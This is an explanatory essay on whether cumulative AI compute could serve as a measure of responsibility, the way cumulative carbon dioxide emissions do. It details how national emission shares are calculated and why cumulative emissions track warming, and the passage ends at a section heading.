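# Cumulative Emissions and Cumulative AI Compute as Measures of Responsibility

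## The question and the quantities it compares

Cumulative carbon dioxide emissions are the sum of all the carbon dioxide that a country, a company or the whole world has released since a chosen start date, usually 1850. Diplomats, campaigners and philosophers use the sum to argue about who should pay for climate change. The United States has the largest total. Evans (2026), in *World's biggest historic polluter*, attributes to the United States 542 of the 2,651 billion tonnes that humans emitted between 1850 and 2025, a little over 20%, and attributes 13% to China. China leads in annual emissions, producing 32% of the world's carbon dioxide from fossil fuels to the United States' 13%, according to *Global carbon dioxide emissions* (2026), a summary by Australia's national science agency, CSIRO. The annual figures leave out land clearing, which the cumulative figures include, but including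 it would not change the order. Anyone who wants to name the country most responsible for climate change therefore has to decide first whether to count one year's emissions or all emissions since the start date.

A similar choice may arise for artificial intelligence. Building and running AI systems takes enormous amounts of computation, or "compute", and a handful of companies in a few countries do most of it. If AI causes large harms, or if governments decide to limit it, someone will have to divide the costs or the allowances. One possible basis is past compute, added up the way analysts add up past carbon emissions. Whether this is a good measure depends on what exactly is counted and how much of the reasoning about carbon also applies to AI.

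### Flows, totals and shares

A flow is an amount per period, such as tonnes of carbon dioxide emitted in a year. A cumulative total, or stock, is the sum of all flows since a stated start date. A party's flow share is its fraction of the latest year's flow, and its stock share is its fraction of the cumulative total.

Suppose there are only two countries, A and B, and they emit as follows.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Total |
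|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 24 |
| B | 1 | 2 | 4 | 9 | 16 |
| Both | 7 | 8 | 10 | 15 | 40 |

A's stock share is 24 out of 40, or 60%, and its flow share in year 4 is 6 out of 15, or 40%. B has 40% of the stock and 60% of the flow, so each country can truthfully say that the other has the larger share on one measure. The result also depends on the start date. If counting begins in year 3, A's total falls to 12 and B's is 13, which puts B ahead on both measures. Stock shares also lag behind flow shares. If both countries held their year-4 rates, B would not overtake A in the count from year 1 until year 7.

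For carbon dioxide the lag is long because one year's emissions are small compared with the cumulative total. According to *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026), the annual account from the Global Carbon Project research consortium, total emissions in 2025, including those from land use, were 42.8 billion tonnes. That is about 1.6% of the total Evans gives for 1850 to 2025. A country could therefore halve its emissions tomorrow and its stock share would hardly change for years.

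### Counting computation

Computers store most of the numbers in an AI system in "floating-point" form, a binary version of scientific notation. One addition or multiplication of two such numbers is a floating-point operation, or FLOP. *Computation used to train notable artificial intelligence systems, by domain* (Our World in Data, 2025) treats the FLOP as the predominant unit for measuring the computation used to train a system. The counts are so large that people write them as powers of ten, such as 10²⁵, which is a one followed by 25 zeros.

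FLOP is an amount. FLOP per second, written FLOP/s, is a rate, and the two are easy to mix up because they differ by a single letter. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, give the example of an Nvidia A100, an older AI chip with a top speed of 312 trillion operations per second. Run it for a week, which is 604,800 seconds, and it performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations. The relation is that of speed to distance. (Real chips spend some of their time waiting for data, so actual totals come out below this.)

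AI developers use computing operations mainly for training and inference. Training produces a model by processing a vast body of data and adjusting the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine how it behaves. Inference is the use of the finished model, for instance to answer a question. A big training run happens once and takes months, while inference continues for as long as people use the model.

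Inference, the running of a trained model, can take as much compute as training. In *AI Cap-and-Trade*, Bornstein and Bedi (2026) considered a model with half a trillion parameters and an exchange of 750 tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Such a model needs roughly two operations per parameter per token, so one exchange takes a little under 8 × 10¹⁴ FLOP. At 2.5 billion prompts a day, the figure they used for OpenAI, a year of answers takes nearly 10²⁷ FLOP, about as much as training one of the largest models at the time. They regarded the estimate as conservative, since models that reason at length before answering produce far more tokens. The International Telecommunication Union, the United Nations agency for digital technologies, likewise reports in *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) that most compute goes into operating models. A "cumulative compute" figure that covers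 only training may therefore leave out most of the compute used.

### Chips delivered, capacity installed, computation performed

Analysts compare different models of AI chip by converting them into H100-equivalents (H100e), which are multiples of the performance of one Nvidia H100, a widely used AI processor. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reported that the world's installed AI computing capacity had passed 15 million H100e by January 2026.

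OpenAI makes a convenient example. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, estimates in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* that the company had the use of about 103,000 H100e at the end of 2023, 386,000 at the end of 2024 and 1.7 million at the end of 2025. From those estimates one can work out different answers to the question of how much compute OpenAI had in 2025:

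- It added about 1.3 million H100e during the year. This is a flow of chips.
- It had 1.7 million H100e installed when the year ended. This is computing capacity, which one could also express in FLOP/s.
- If the fleet grew steadily, it averaged about 1 million H100e over the year. An H100 can perform at most about 10¹⁵ operations per second of the kind AI training mainly uses, so the most the fleet could have computed in 2025 is around 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP. This is computation performed, or rather a ceiling on it.

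Installed capacity causes most of the confusion because it is both a stock and a rate. It is a stock relative to chip sales, equal to all the chips delivered minus those that have failed or been scrapped. It is a rate relative to computation, because it sets how fast operations can accumulate. Epoch AI's table of the total computing power of Nvidia's chips has a column headed "Cumulative FLOP/s". The heading is correct because the table adds up hardware, but the total is still an amount per second and doesn't show how long anyone has been running the machines. If one developer's fleet is three years old and another developer switched on an identical fleet last month, they have the same capacity but very different histories of use.

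A fleet can also shrink, when its owner retires old chips. The number of operations already performed never goes down.

The counterpart of cumulative emissions is the total computation performed since a start date, measured in FLOP. Chip deliveries and installed capacity are at best evidence for estimating it. For carbon, the matching series would be coal plants built per year for deliveries, coal capacity standing for installed capacity, and tonnes emitted for computation performed. A ranking of countries by installed AI chips is easy to mistake for a ranking by cumulative compute, but the two may differ. The growth rates differ as well. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) puts growth in the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter at 2.5 times a year, and growth in the compute behind the leading language models at 5 times a year.

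### The argument from historical totals

People who appeal to historical emissions seldom spell out every step. In a form general enough to cover carbon and compute alike, the argument runs:

1. Observers can measure the cumulative total and assign parts of it to particular parties.
2. The harm is roughly proportional to the total.
3. Contributing to a harm creates a duty to bear its costs, or to accept limits on causing more.
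4. So the parties' shares of the total should determine how they divide those costs or limits.

Step 4 follows from the other steps only on two unstated assumptions. The first is that the duty grows in proportion to the contribution. The second is that nothing else, such as a party's wealth, how much it gained, or whether it could have known better, should change the division. Someone could accept that contributors owe something and still think the richest should pay most.

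For carbon dioxide, premise 1 is well supported. Records of fuel production and use allow decent estimates of national totals back to 1850, though emissions from land clearing are harder to reconstruct and different counting rules give somewhat different totals. *Filling the Fund for Responding to Loss and Damage* (2025), by the Loss and Damage Collaboration, a group that campaigns for payments to countries suffering climate damage, puts the American share of historic emissions at 23.83%, several points above the figure from Evans. That gap matters for calculating how much each country should pay, but the United States has the largest share by either count.

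Premise 2 has even better support, at least if "harm" means warming. A tonne of carbon dioxide adds about the same amount of warming whoever emits it and, within broad limits, whenever they emit it. Scientists can therefore calculate a carbon budget, the total that can still be emitted before warming reaches a given level. The Global Carbon Project puts the remaining budget for 1.5°C at 150 billion tonnes. The premise has weaker support if "harm" means damage, since a second degree of warming may well do more damage than the first.

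No measurement could settle premise 3 or the conclusion drawn from it. Philosophers disagree about how to judge emitters who did not know that carbon dioxide was dangerous, and about whether people alive now inherit the debts of the dead. The Loss and Damage Collaboration still uses the argument to derive a sum of money directly from America's historical share. If the United Nations' Fund for Responding to Loss and Damage operated on a hypothetical scale of $400 billion, the group would set America's fair contribution at 0.54% of its GDP a year.

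The science behind the carbon argument is firm and people dispute its ethics, but the AI argument is already in doubt at its empirical step, premise 2. Heim and Koessler, who favor using compute to pick out which models regulators should examine, call it an "imperfect proxy for risk": some models that took a great deal of compute may be harmless, and some that took little may be dangerous. They are also discussing the risk from a single model, whereas premise 2 requires that the harm from everything a developer or country has ever done with AI rises in step with all the operations it has ever performed. The economist Christoph, who wants to regulate compute much as the European Union regulates carbon, writes in *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* (2026), "Compute is not harm." If cumulative harm does not rise in step with cumulative compute, the duty in premise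 3 may still exist, but cumulative compute would be the wrong way to measure it.

### Has anyone proposed it?

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a proposal to divide responsibility for AI by cumulative compute, though many people have borrowed other parts of climate policy.

The closest parallel is in Delegation Risk Framework's *Carbon Budgets & Large-Scale Allocation*, published on an anonymous, undated website. It describes a hypothetical fixed budget of AI risk that organizations share. One way to divide the budget is by past use, so an organization that has deployed 20% of AI compute receives 20% of the budget. This is grandfathering, the practice of giving out future allowances in proportion to past use, and the website lists the objection that it rewards incumbents and penalizes newcomers. The responsibility argument would instead have an organization with 20% of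 past use pay 20% of the bill or accept a smaller allowance from now on. A historical share alone can therefore support either policy.

Most of what AI proposals borrow from climate policy comes from carbon markets. Christoph would cap the compute available for high-stakes training runs within a given period and let developers trade permits. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) summarizes a plan by Larsen and colleagues to auction permits to build new compute. In *The Intelligence Dividend*, Valenti suggests a fee on the electricity of large AI data centers as the start of a public fund. None of these proposals would charge anyone for past use.

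Others start from compensation. *Building an AI Superfund* (Frazier, 2024) takes as its model a Vermont law that bills large fossil-fuel companies for their past emissions, which comes close to historical responsibility. But in discussing how an AI version might divide the costs, Frazier cites which companies have released the most advanced models and how many people use them. An earlier plan for an industry-financed fund, *The AI Liability Puzzle and A Fund-Based Work-Around* (2019), would set contributions by sector, taking into account what victims could expect to win in court. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) compares compensation schemes for vaccine injuries, nuclear accidents and other cross-border harms, but deliberately does not design one for AI.

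Some proposals for AI governance also borrow from the climate treaties, above all the principle of "common but differentiated responsibilities", under which all countries share a duty but do not owe the same. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) recommends the principle for AI, with obligations that depend on a country's level of development, technological capacity and "governance foundation", but does not list past compute as a factor. Ray's *Common but Different Futures* (2021) notes that the climate principle rests partly on the stock of emissions built up over time, and urges developing countries to explore the principle for AI. However, Ray is concerned with the carbon emitted by AI data centers, so the quantity to add up is still carbon.

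When asked directly who is responsible for AI risks, experts assign responsibility by role. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts, who rated the responsibility of different kinds of actor from 1 to 5. Developers of general-purpose models received a median score of 4 or 5 on nearly all of 24 risks. Governments and regulators scored about as high on most of them, and users were rated moderately responsible at most. The survey defined responsibility as a mixture of obligation, capability and causal influence, so a regulator could rank near the top without ever having trained a model.

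One likely reason for the gap is that many of these writers want to change what developers do next, and a charge on operations already performed comes too late for that. The compensation schemes do concern past events, but they involve tracing a particular injury to the system or industry behind it, and a developer's lifetime total of FLOP is at most weak evidence of that link.

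## How national shares of cumulative carbon dioxide are calculated

Evans, who writes for the climate news website Carbon Brief, divided the United States' 542 billion tonnes of cumulative carbon dioxide emissions by the world's 2,651 billion to get a share of 20.4%. The same calculation gives China 12.7%, from 336 billion tonnes, and Russia 7.0%, from 185 billion. The 27 countries of the European Union together account for about 12%. The United States has emitted more than the 133 lowest-emitting countries combined, where more than 3 billion people live.

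To calculate national shares, Carbon Brief counts carbon dioxide from fossil fuels, cement and changes in land use, such as clearing forest. It assigns each tonne to the country where it was emitted, based on today's borders, regardless of who governed the place at the time or who bought the resulting goods. Other analysts make different choices, some of which change the ranking of countries.

### Where the numbers come from

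Researchers almost always calculate a country's carbon dioxide emissions from fuel records rather than measuring them directly. As Evans (2021) explains in *Which countries are historically responsible for climate change?*, they take the amounts of coal, oil and gas the country produced, traded and used, and multiply them by the carbon dioxide each fuel gives off when it burns. The Swedish geochemist Arvid Högbom made a rough version of this calculation in 1894. His work implied that burning coal released about 1.8 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, compared with a modern estimate of 1.3 billion for 1890.

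The records get thinner further back, but this matters less than one might expect. Few countries burned much fossil fuel in the 19th century, and the world's fossil emissions in 1850 were only about half a percent of those in 2021. There are oddities all the same. China has no fossil emissions in the data until around 1900, although people there had burned coal for many centuries. Gregg Marland, who worked on the main historical series for decades, told Evans that a large missing use of coal seemed unlikely. Jones, Peters and colleagues (2023), in *National contributions to climate change due to historical emissions of carbon dioxide*, give the uncertainty in annual fossil emissions as 5% for the world and for most industrialized countries, and 10% elsewhere. (These are one-sigma ranges, meaning that the true value should fall inside them about two times in three.)

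Emissions from land use are much harder to calculate. Researchers estimate them with "bookkeeping models", which combine the area of forest, cropland and pasture in each year with the carbon that a hectare of each holds in its plants and soil. When a forest becomes a field, the model counts the difference as emissions over the following years, and when trees grow back it subtracts the carbon they absorb. But worldwide statistics on farmland begin only in 1961, and those on forest area in 1990. For earlier years, modelers rely on substitutes such as population growth and regional histories. Jones and colleagues put the uncertainty at 50% for the world and probably higher for single countries. For China, one of the two main land-use datasets shows large-scale tree planting since the mid-20th century, which would make the land a net absorber of carbon, while the other shows widespread forest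 loss. Even recent estimates remain uncertain despite better monitoring. *Global Carbon Budget 2025* gives land-use emissions for 2024 as 1.3 billion tonnes of carbon, plus or minus 0.7.

Errors of this size affect shares less than totals, because an error common to all countries largely cancels in the division. In the data of Jones and colleagues, the United States caused 24.4% of the warming from fossil carbon dioxide and 12.8% of the warming from land-use carbon dioxide, and fossil sources caused about 70% of the combined warming. These figures imply that the American share of the combined warming would fall from 20.9% to about 20% if every country's land-use emissions were really 50% higher, and rise to about 22% if they were 50% lower.

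Errors that differ between countries distort national shares more. *A Comparative Analysis of Greenhouse Gas Emissions by Developed and Developing Countries* (Beynon, Wickstead and Veale, 2026), written for the Center for Global Development, a think tank, compares the major datasets. With land use included, the estimates of the American share of carbon dioxide emitted since 1850 range from 19.6% to 21.0%, while those for Russia range from 5.0% to 8.9%. The 7.0% for Russia in Carbon Brief's ranking is therefore much less certain than the 20.4% for the United States.

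Border changes also add some guesswork. The Global Carbon Project, which supplies most of the underlying data, reports emissions for today's countries for every year. For states that broke up, such as Czechoslovakia and the Soviet Union, it applies each successor's share of emissions at the time of the break-up to all earlier years. Estonia's 1950 emissions are therefore calculated as the Soviet total for that year multiplied by Estonia's share at the break-up. Emissions from international flights and shipping are not assigned to any country. They would have ranked 11th in Evans's 2021 list if they had been counted as one.

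### The United States, China, the EU and India under the main choices

The table below gives percentages of the world total. All the cumulative rows except the warming row use the Our World in Data series as tabulated by Beynon and colleagues, so differences among them come from the accounting choice and not from the dataset. The warming row uses an updated version of the dataset by Jones and colleagues. The annual shares are those CSIRO reported.

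| What is counted | United States | China | EU | India |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon dioxide with land use, 1850–2024 | 19.6 | 12.8 | 11.2 | 3.8 |
| Fossil carbon dioxide only, 1850–2024 | 24.2 | 15.8 | 16.7 | 3.7 |
| Carbon dioxide with land use, 1990–2024 | 15.6 | 20.1 | 9.0 | 4.8 |
| Fossil carbon dioxide only, 1990–2024 | 18.6 | 23.6 | 11.4 | 5.4 |
| Carbon dioxide with land use, 1850–2024, colonies' emissions assigned to the ruling power | 19.8 | 12.9 | 13.3 | 3.0 |
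| Three main greenhouse gases with land use, 1850–2024 | 18.2 | 12.6 | 11.9 | 4.9 |
| Warming caused by those three gases, 1850–2024 | 17.7 | 13.0 | 10.5 | 4.8 |
| Fossil carbon dioxide in the latest year | 13 | 32 | 6 | 8 |

The first row is closest to Carbon Brief's measure. Its figure for the United States is slightly lower because it comes from one bookkeeping model, while Carbon Brief uses data that average three such models.

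### Fossil fuels alone, or land use as well

Leaving out land use and counting only fossil emissions raises the American share from 19.6% to 24.2% and moves the EU ahead of China. Shares fall most for countries with large tropical forests. Brazil's drops from 4.9% to 1.0%, and Indonesia's from 3.4% to 1.0%.

The effect is this large because clearing land was the main source of carbon dioxide for much of the period. According to *How colonial rule radically shifts historical responsibility for climate change* (Evans and Viisainen, 2023), annual fossil emissions first overtook land-use emissions in 1947, and land use still makes up 29% of the total since 1850. Many European countries had cleared most of their forests before 1850, so the total excludes that clearing but includes emissions from the settlement of the American interior and the felling of the Brazilian rainforest. Including land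 use therefore favors Europe partly because the count starts in 1850.

### The start date

Counting from 1850 is practical because climate scientists usually measure warming against the average temperature of 1850 to 1900, and data on earlier emissions are patchy. Moving the start back to 1750 would add less than 4 billion tonnes of fossil carbon dioxide, nearly three-quarters of it British, and raise Britain's share by 0.1 percentage points. Emissions from land use would matter more. Evans and Viisainen cite a model that puts them at 93 billion tonnes for 1750 to 1850, with nearly a quarter from China. A 2012 study led by the geographer Julia Pongratz went back to the year 800 and found that pre-industrial land clearing adds two or three percentage points to Asia's share of present warming and takes about as much from North America and Europe.

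Moving the start date forward has a far greater effect. If the count begins in 1990, the American share with land use falls from 19.6% to 15.6% and China's rises from 12.8% to 20.1%. This is the only choice in the table under which the United States no longer has the largest share. It has this effect because 58% of the fossil carbon dioxide emitted since 1850 dates from 1990 or later, by Beynon and colleagues' figures. The exact start year affects the shares little if it falls before the 1950s, but a great deal if it falls after the 1970s.

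Analysts choose 1990 as a starting year because some people think emitters are responsible only for what they emitted once they could have known the danger, and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations' climate science body, published its first report that year.

### Territory, consumption and empire

Carbon Brief's headline figures are territorial, meaning they assign emissions to the country where they occur. An alternative method assigns them to the country that consumes the goods, so the carbon dioxide from a Chinese factory making toys for American children counts as American. This makes little difference to the cumulative shares. Evans found in 2021 that it added 0.3 percentage points to the American share and took 1.1 from China's, and the ranking of the ten largest emitters did not change.

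The adjustment for trade is incomplete because the data it requires start in 1990 and cover only fossil fuels and cement. A longer series might not change national shares in the same direction, since today's rich countries were once the exporters. In 1890, nearly 20% of Britain's energy went into making goods for export, and a full consumption account would assign the emissions from those goods to the countries that bought them.

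Colonial attribution assigns emissions to the country that governed a territory when they were released. Evans and Viisainen used a database of which countries were under foreign rule in each year to reassign all emissions under that rule to the ruling power. Britain's share rose from 3.0% to 5.1%, which put it ahead of India, whose own total fell by 15%. The Netherlands' share rose from 0.5% to 1.4%, mostly because of forests cleared in Indonesia. Russia's share rose by two-fifths, to 9.3%, because they assigned it the emissions of the other Soviet republics. The American and Chinese shares hardly changed.

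Almost all of the change for western Europe comes from land use, because most of its colonies became independent before their fossil emissions took off. On fossil emissions alone, Beynon and colleagues find that colonial attribution raises Britain's share only from 4.3% to 4.5% and lowers the EU's from 16.7% to 16.5%. The EU's share probably falls because the method assigns the Soviet-era emissions of the Baltic states, now EU members, to Russia. Evans and Viisainen regard full attribution to the ruling power and full attribution to the former colony as two extremes, with the fair answer somewhere in between.

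### Carbon dioxide, all gases, or warming

Carbon dioxide is the largest cause of warming, but methane and nitrous oxide also contribute. The usual way to add the gases together is to weight each by its global warming potential, the heat that a tonne of it traps over 100 years relative to a tonne of carbon dioxide. Methane has a weight of 27 to 30, depending on its source, and nitrous oxide 273. Counting all three gases this way lowers the American share since 1850 to 18.2% and raises India's to 4.9%, because rice fields and livestock emit a lot of methane.

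This weighting works badly for a historical total. Methane lasts only about a decade in the air, so the methane that a Victorian coal mine released has long since gone, and yet the sum counts it as if it were still there in full. Jones and colleagues therefore use a different formula for methane. With the constants they chose, it amounts to

CO₂-equivalent = 1.13 × W × (0.25 × M + 75 × r)

where W is the 100-year weight, M is all the methane emitted since the start date, and r is the average amount emitted per year over the last 20 years. The term with r dominates for anyone who is still emitting at a steady rate, because a steady source keeps topping up the methane in the air.

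Suppose one country has emitted a million tonnes of methane from fossil sources a year for the last 100 years, and a second emitted two million tonnes a year for 50 years and stopped in 1980. Each has emitted 100 million tonnes, or about 3 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent under the ordinary weighting, with W at 29.8. Under the formula, the country that is still emitting has 3.4 billion tonnes and the country that stopped has 0.8 billion.

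Jones and colleagues then convert all the emissions into degrees of warming using the TCRE, the warming caused per unit of cumulative carbon dioxide emissions. For carbon dioxide alone, this conversion leaves the shares unchanged because it multiplies every country's total by the same constant. For the three gases together, it raises the shares of countries with high recent methane emissions. In the original data, which end in 2021, the United States accounts for 20.9% of the warming from carbon dioxide and 17.3% of the warming from all three gases. The EU's share also falls, from 11.8% to 10.4%, while China's rises from 11.5% to 12.3%. In the updated data in the table, which run to 2024, the United States' share is 17.7% and China's is 13.0%.

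### Developed countries as a group

Negotiators argue about groups of countries more often than about single ones. The 1992 United Nations climate convention lists developed countries in its Annex I, which now has 42 members, including Russia and Turkey. Annex II is a narrower list of the 23 countries with a formal duty to provide climate finance.

Beynon and colleagues tested the common belief that developed countries are responsible for most of climate change. The datasets' estimates of global emissions differ by 14% for all greenhouse gases since 1850 and by nearly 30% for carbon dioxide including land use. Their estimates of each group's share are much closer. Annex I countries account for 49–51% of all greenhouse gas emissions since 1850, and Annex II countries for 36–39%. Measured by warming, the shares are 46% and 34%. For emissions since 1990, they are 36–39% and 29–32%.

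Those numbers are well below what people expect. When Beynon informally polled dozens of colleagues and contacts, including some climate negotiators, nearly all thought that the Annex II countries alone had emitted at least 60% of greenhouse gases since 1850, and most said over 75%. Without colonial adjustments, the highest share Beynon and colleagues could get was 62%, which covered all of Annex I and counted only fossil carbon dioxide.

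The agreement between datasets is slightly weaker evidence of their accuracy than it seems, because they draw on much of the same primary data and on each other. Their differences can also offset one another. For Annex I countries between 1850 and 1870, for example, one dataset has much higher fossil and industrial emissions than another but much lower land-use emissions, so the totals are close.

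Annex I's share of cumulative carbon dioxide emissions is also falling. Evans and Viisainen (2024), in *China's emissions have now caused more global warming than EU*, put it at 61% in 1992 and 52% in 2024, and expected developing countries to account for the majority by about 2030.

### Dividing by population

Annex I countries had 17% of the world's population in 2024, so even half of the total is far more than their share of people. Evans and Viisainen divided cumulative emissions by 2024 population and got 1,570 tonnes of carbon dioxide per person in the United States, 682 in the EU and 227 in China.

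Dividing a country's cumulative emissions by its present population assigns all of its past emissions to the people living there now. Another method calculates emissions per person for each year, using that year's population, and adds up the results. The two methods rank countries very differently. In Evans's 2021 figures, New Zealand ranks 13th when its total is divided by the present population, with 962 tonnes per person, and first when the yearly figures are added up, with 5,764. Settlers there cleared huge areas of forest in the 19th century, when the population was tiny, and the very high emissions per person from those few years remain in the total. Beynon and colleagues prefer a weighted average, which divides total emissions by the sum of the population in every year and so gives more weight to years when more people were alive.

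Pierre Friedlingstein, a climate scientist at the University of Exeter, warned in Evans's 2021 article against reading any of these numbers as a country's share of responsibility, since the climate responds to total tonnes, not tonnes per head. Beynon and colleagues add a practical objection. If a country of one million people and a country of one billion had equal emissions per person and were charged the same total on that basis, each resident of the smaller country would pay 1,000 times as much. This is a good reason not to divide a bill between countries by per-person emissions alone, but it doesn't rule out using them to set a rate and then multiplying by population.

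The anthropologist Jason Hickel accounted for population in another way, in a 2020 study that Beynon and colleagues discuss. He started with a safe limit for the atmosphere, gave everyone an equal right to the emissions within it, and counted only what each country had emitted beyond its allotment. On that basis, Annex I countries are responsible for 90% of the excess. People sometimes misquote this figure as a share of total emissions. A country that has stayed within its allotment counts for zero, however many tonnes it has emitted. China was still within its allotment in 2015, when the data ended.

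### Counting by producer

Researchers can also attribute emissions to the companies that extracted the fuel instead of to countries. The Carbon Majors database, which Richard Heede first released in 2013, does this for large producers of oil, gas, coal and cement. InfluenceMap, the think tank that now runs the database, describes the method in its *Carbon Majors 2024 Data Update*. Analysts take each company's production, mostly from its own reports, and multiply it by the carbon dioxide that each unit of fuel releases when customers burn it. Emissions from burning the fuel make up nearly 90% of the database's total. The rest come from the companies' own operations, such as flaring and methane leaks. Where a centrally planned coal industry had no separate companies, or they played only a small part, the database counts the state as the producer.

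The result is a list of 178 producers whose products account for 70% of all fossil and cement carbon dioxide emitted since 1750. The former Soviet Union comes first with 6.5%, then China's coal industry up to 2004 with 5.1%, Saudi Aramco with 3.7% and Chevron with 3.1%. Cumulative and annual shares also differ for producers. Chevron's share of emissions in 2024 was 1.3%, and the ten largest producers that year were all state-owned or majority state-owned.

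The producer method needs a rule for mergers. InfluenceMap assigns a purchased company's entire past production to the buyer, so a single purchase can add a century of emissions to the buyer's total.

Saudi Arabia's territorial emissions make up 1.1% of the world's fossil carbon dioxide since 1850. That is less than a third of Saudi Aramco's share by production, because other countries burned most of the oil. Territorial and producer accounts cover the same emissions, so adding a company's share to a country's would count many tonnes twice. Some American states have passed laws that use producer accounts to bill fossil fuel producers.

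### Cumulative shares beside annual shares

The annual shares leave out land use, so they are best compared with the cumulative fossil shares. The United States accounts for 24.2% of cumulative fossil emissions and 13% of annual emissions, while China accounts for 15.8% and 32%. India's annual share, at 8%, is also about twice its cumulative share. Of the four, the EU has the smallest annual share relative to its cumulative share, at 6% compared with 16.7%.

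With land use included, China's cumulative total overtook the EU's in 2023, by 312 billion tonnes to 303 billion. The United States is still 206 billion tonnes ahead of China. China's fossil emissions now exceed America's by roughly 7 billion tonnes a year, so if both countries' emissions stayed constant, China would catch up in a little under 30 years, leaving land use aside. Evans and Viisainen think constant emissions are implausible. They used the International Energy Agency's projections from 2024, in which Chinese emissions fall steeply under policies already in place or announced, and concluded that China may never overtake the United States.

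### Which choices are factual

Some of these choices have a right answer if the aim is to measure who caused the warming. Carbon dioxide from a burning forest warms the planet as much as carbon dioxide from a power station, so land use should be counted even though the data are poor. Methane and nitrous oxide should be counted too, and a formula that accounts for methane's short life is more accurate than one that doesn't. Which dataset is most accurate is also a factual question, but nobody can answer it yet for land use in Russia or China.

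The choice of start date is partly a factual question and partly a moral one. Emissions from 1900 contributed to present warming, and a count that begins in 1990 leaves them out. People who prefer 1990 usually accept this and are making a claim about blame.

The choice between assigning emissions by territory, consumption, colonial rule or production depends on what one thinks responsibility requires, such as control over the act or profit from it, and measurement cannot settle it. For example, an Australian company might mine a tonne of coal that a Chinese steelworks burns to make a part for an American car. If the miner, the steelworks or the driver had not acted, that tonne would have stayed in the ground. Measurement also cannot settle whether to divide by population, which makes sense only to someone who already thinks that people, rather than states, have claims on the atmosphere.

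## Why total past emissions track warming

A country's total carbon dioxide emissions since 1850 are close to a direct measure of the warming it caused, because a tonne emitted in 1900 and a tonne emitted in 2000 have added nearly the same amount of warming. The total would be a poor guide to who caused climate change if carbon dioxide disappeared from the air within a few years, or if a tonne caused much more warming in some decades than in others.

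### From tonnes to degrees

Climate scientists express the relation as a single multiplication:

warming = TCRE × cumulative emissions

Jones and colleagues calculated national shares of warming using the transient climate response to cumulative emissions (TCRE), which converts emissions into warming. The IPCC's 2021 assessment gave a best estimate of 0.45°C per 1,000 billion tonnes, with a likely range of 0.27°C to 0.63°C. At the best estimate, the American total of 542 billion tonnes has caused about 0.542 × 0.45 = 0.24°C of warming, and the likely range gives 0.15°C to 0.34°C. The uncertainty in TCRE doesn't change national shares of the warming.

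The formula also fits the historical record. The IPCC estimates that humans emitted 2,390 billion tonnes of CO2 between 1850 and 2019, which at 0.45°C per 1,000 billion comes to 1.08°C. Its separate estimate of human-caused warming by the 2010s is 1.07°C. The match is partly luck, because the second figure also includes warming from other gases and cooling from aerosols, the fine particles in air pollution, which Evans points out roughly cancel.

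### Why the relation is nearly a straight line

Alexander Winkler and colleagues name three processes that connect emissions to temperature: the land and ocean absorb some of the carbon dioxide, the rest traps heat in the atmosphere, and the ocean takes up part of that heat. Each process is nonlinear, but in many climate models the nonlinearities appear to cancel out, so warming is roughly proportional to total emissions.

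Part of the balance concerns the amount of carbon dioxide already in the air. Each addition traps less heat than the one before, because the gas already absorbs much of the radiation it can. The mathematician Ian Enting, in *Attribution of Responsibility for Climate Change* (2007), uses a standard formula for this:

extra heat trapped = 5.35 × ln(C / 280)

Here C is the concentration in parts per million, 280 is roughly the pre-industrial level, and the result is in watts per square meter. Going from 280 to 380 traps an extra 1.6 watts, and going from 380 to 480 adds only another 1.25. On its own, this would make later emissions less harmful than earlier ones. But the land and ocean absorb some of what we emit (49% over the past decade, according to CSIRO's *Global carbon budget*), and the fraction they absorb shrinks as emissions accumulate. More of each later tonne therefore stays in the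 air, which makes up for its weaker effect.

The warming from a tonne of carbon dioxide also stays roughly level over time, because two effects offset each other. The amount left in the atmosphere falls, quickly at first and then very slowly, which reduces the warming. About 15% stays for thousands of years, according to Enting, in *Automatic differentiation in the analysis of strategies for mitigation of global change* (2005). Meanwhile, the ocean warms slowly, and for a long time it holds the surface temperature below the level it would eventually reach. As the ocean catches up, this cooling effect weakens, which roughly offsets the decline in carbon dioxide.

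Warming from carbon dioxide therefore stops only when net emissions reach zero. The IPCC is less sure how completely it stops, and puts the uncertainty about warming after net zero at plus or minus 420 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, or about 0.19°C either way.

### Four properties that make the total a fair measure

The straight-line relation gives cumulative carbon dioxide four properties that a measure of contribution ought to have:

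- **The effect persists.** Emissions from a century ago still warm the planet, so there is a physical reason to count them. When the pandemic cut emissions in 2020, the concentration of carbon dioxide kept rising, and the IPCC reports no detectable slowdown in its growth.
- **Units are interchangeable.** Carbon dioxide mixes through the whole atmosphere. A tonne from a Texan power station has the same effect on global temperature as a tonne from a burning forest in Indonesia.
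- **Contributions add up.** The United States caused about 0.24°C and China, with 336 billion tonnes, about 0.15°C. Together they caused about 0.39°C. Doing this for every source gives the world total, with nothing left over and nothing counted twice.
- **Order does not matter.** Had China industrialized first and the United States second, with the same totals, the planet would be about as warm as it is now and each country's share would be the same.

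Some of these properties do not require warming to be proportional to cumulative emissions. *Cumulative emissions accounting of greenhouse gases due to path independence* (2020) distinguishes proportionality from "path independence", which means that warming depends on total emissions and not on their timing. *Path independence of climate and carbon cycle response* (Herrington and Zickfeld, 2014) examined path independence over a broad range of cumulative emissions. If warming rose with the square of the total, it would still be path-independent, and who emitted first would still not affect the final temperature. But the warming calculated for each country separately would no longer sum to the warming from all of them, because that requires proportionality.

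The properties hold only approximately. Very recent emissions have not yet had their full effect, as Enting's calculations show, so a total slightly overstates the warming so far from countries whose emissions are mostly new. The relation may also change when carbon dioxide is removed. The IPCC found limited evidence for applying TCRE when the world removes more carbon dioxide than it emits. It estimates that removing a tonne could lower the concentration by up to 10% less than emitting a tonne raises it, so a country that removed everything it had ever emitted might not quite cancel its contribution.

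### Methane depends on the recent rate

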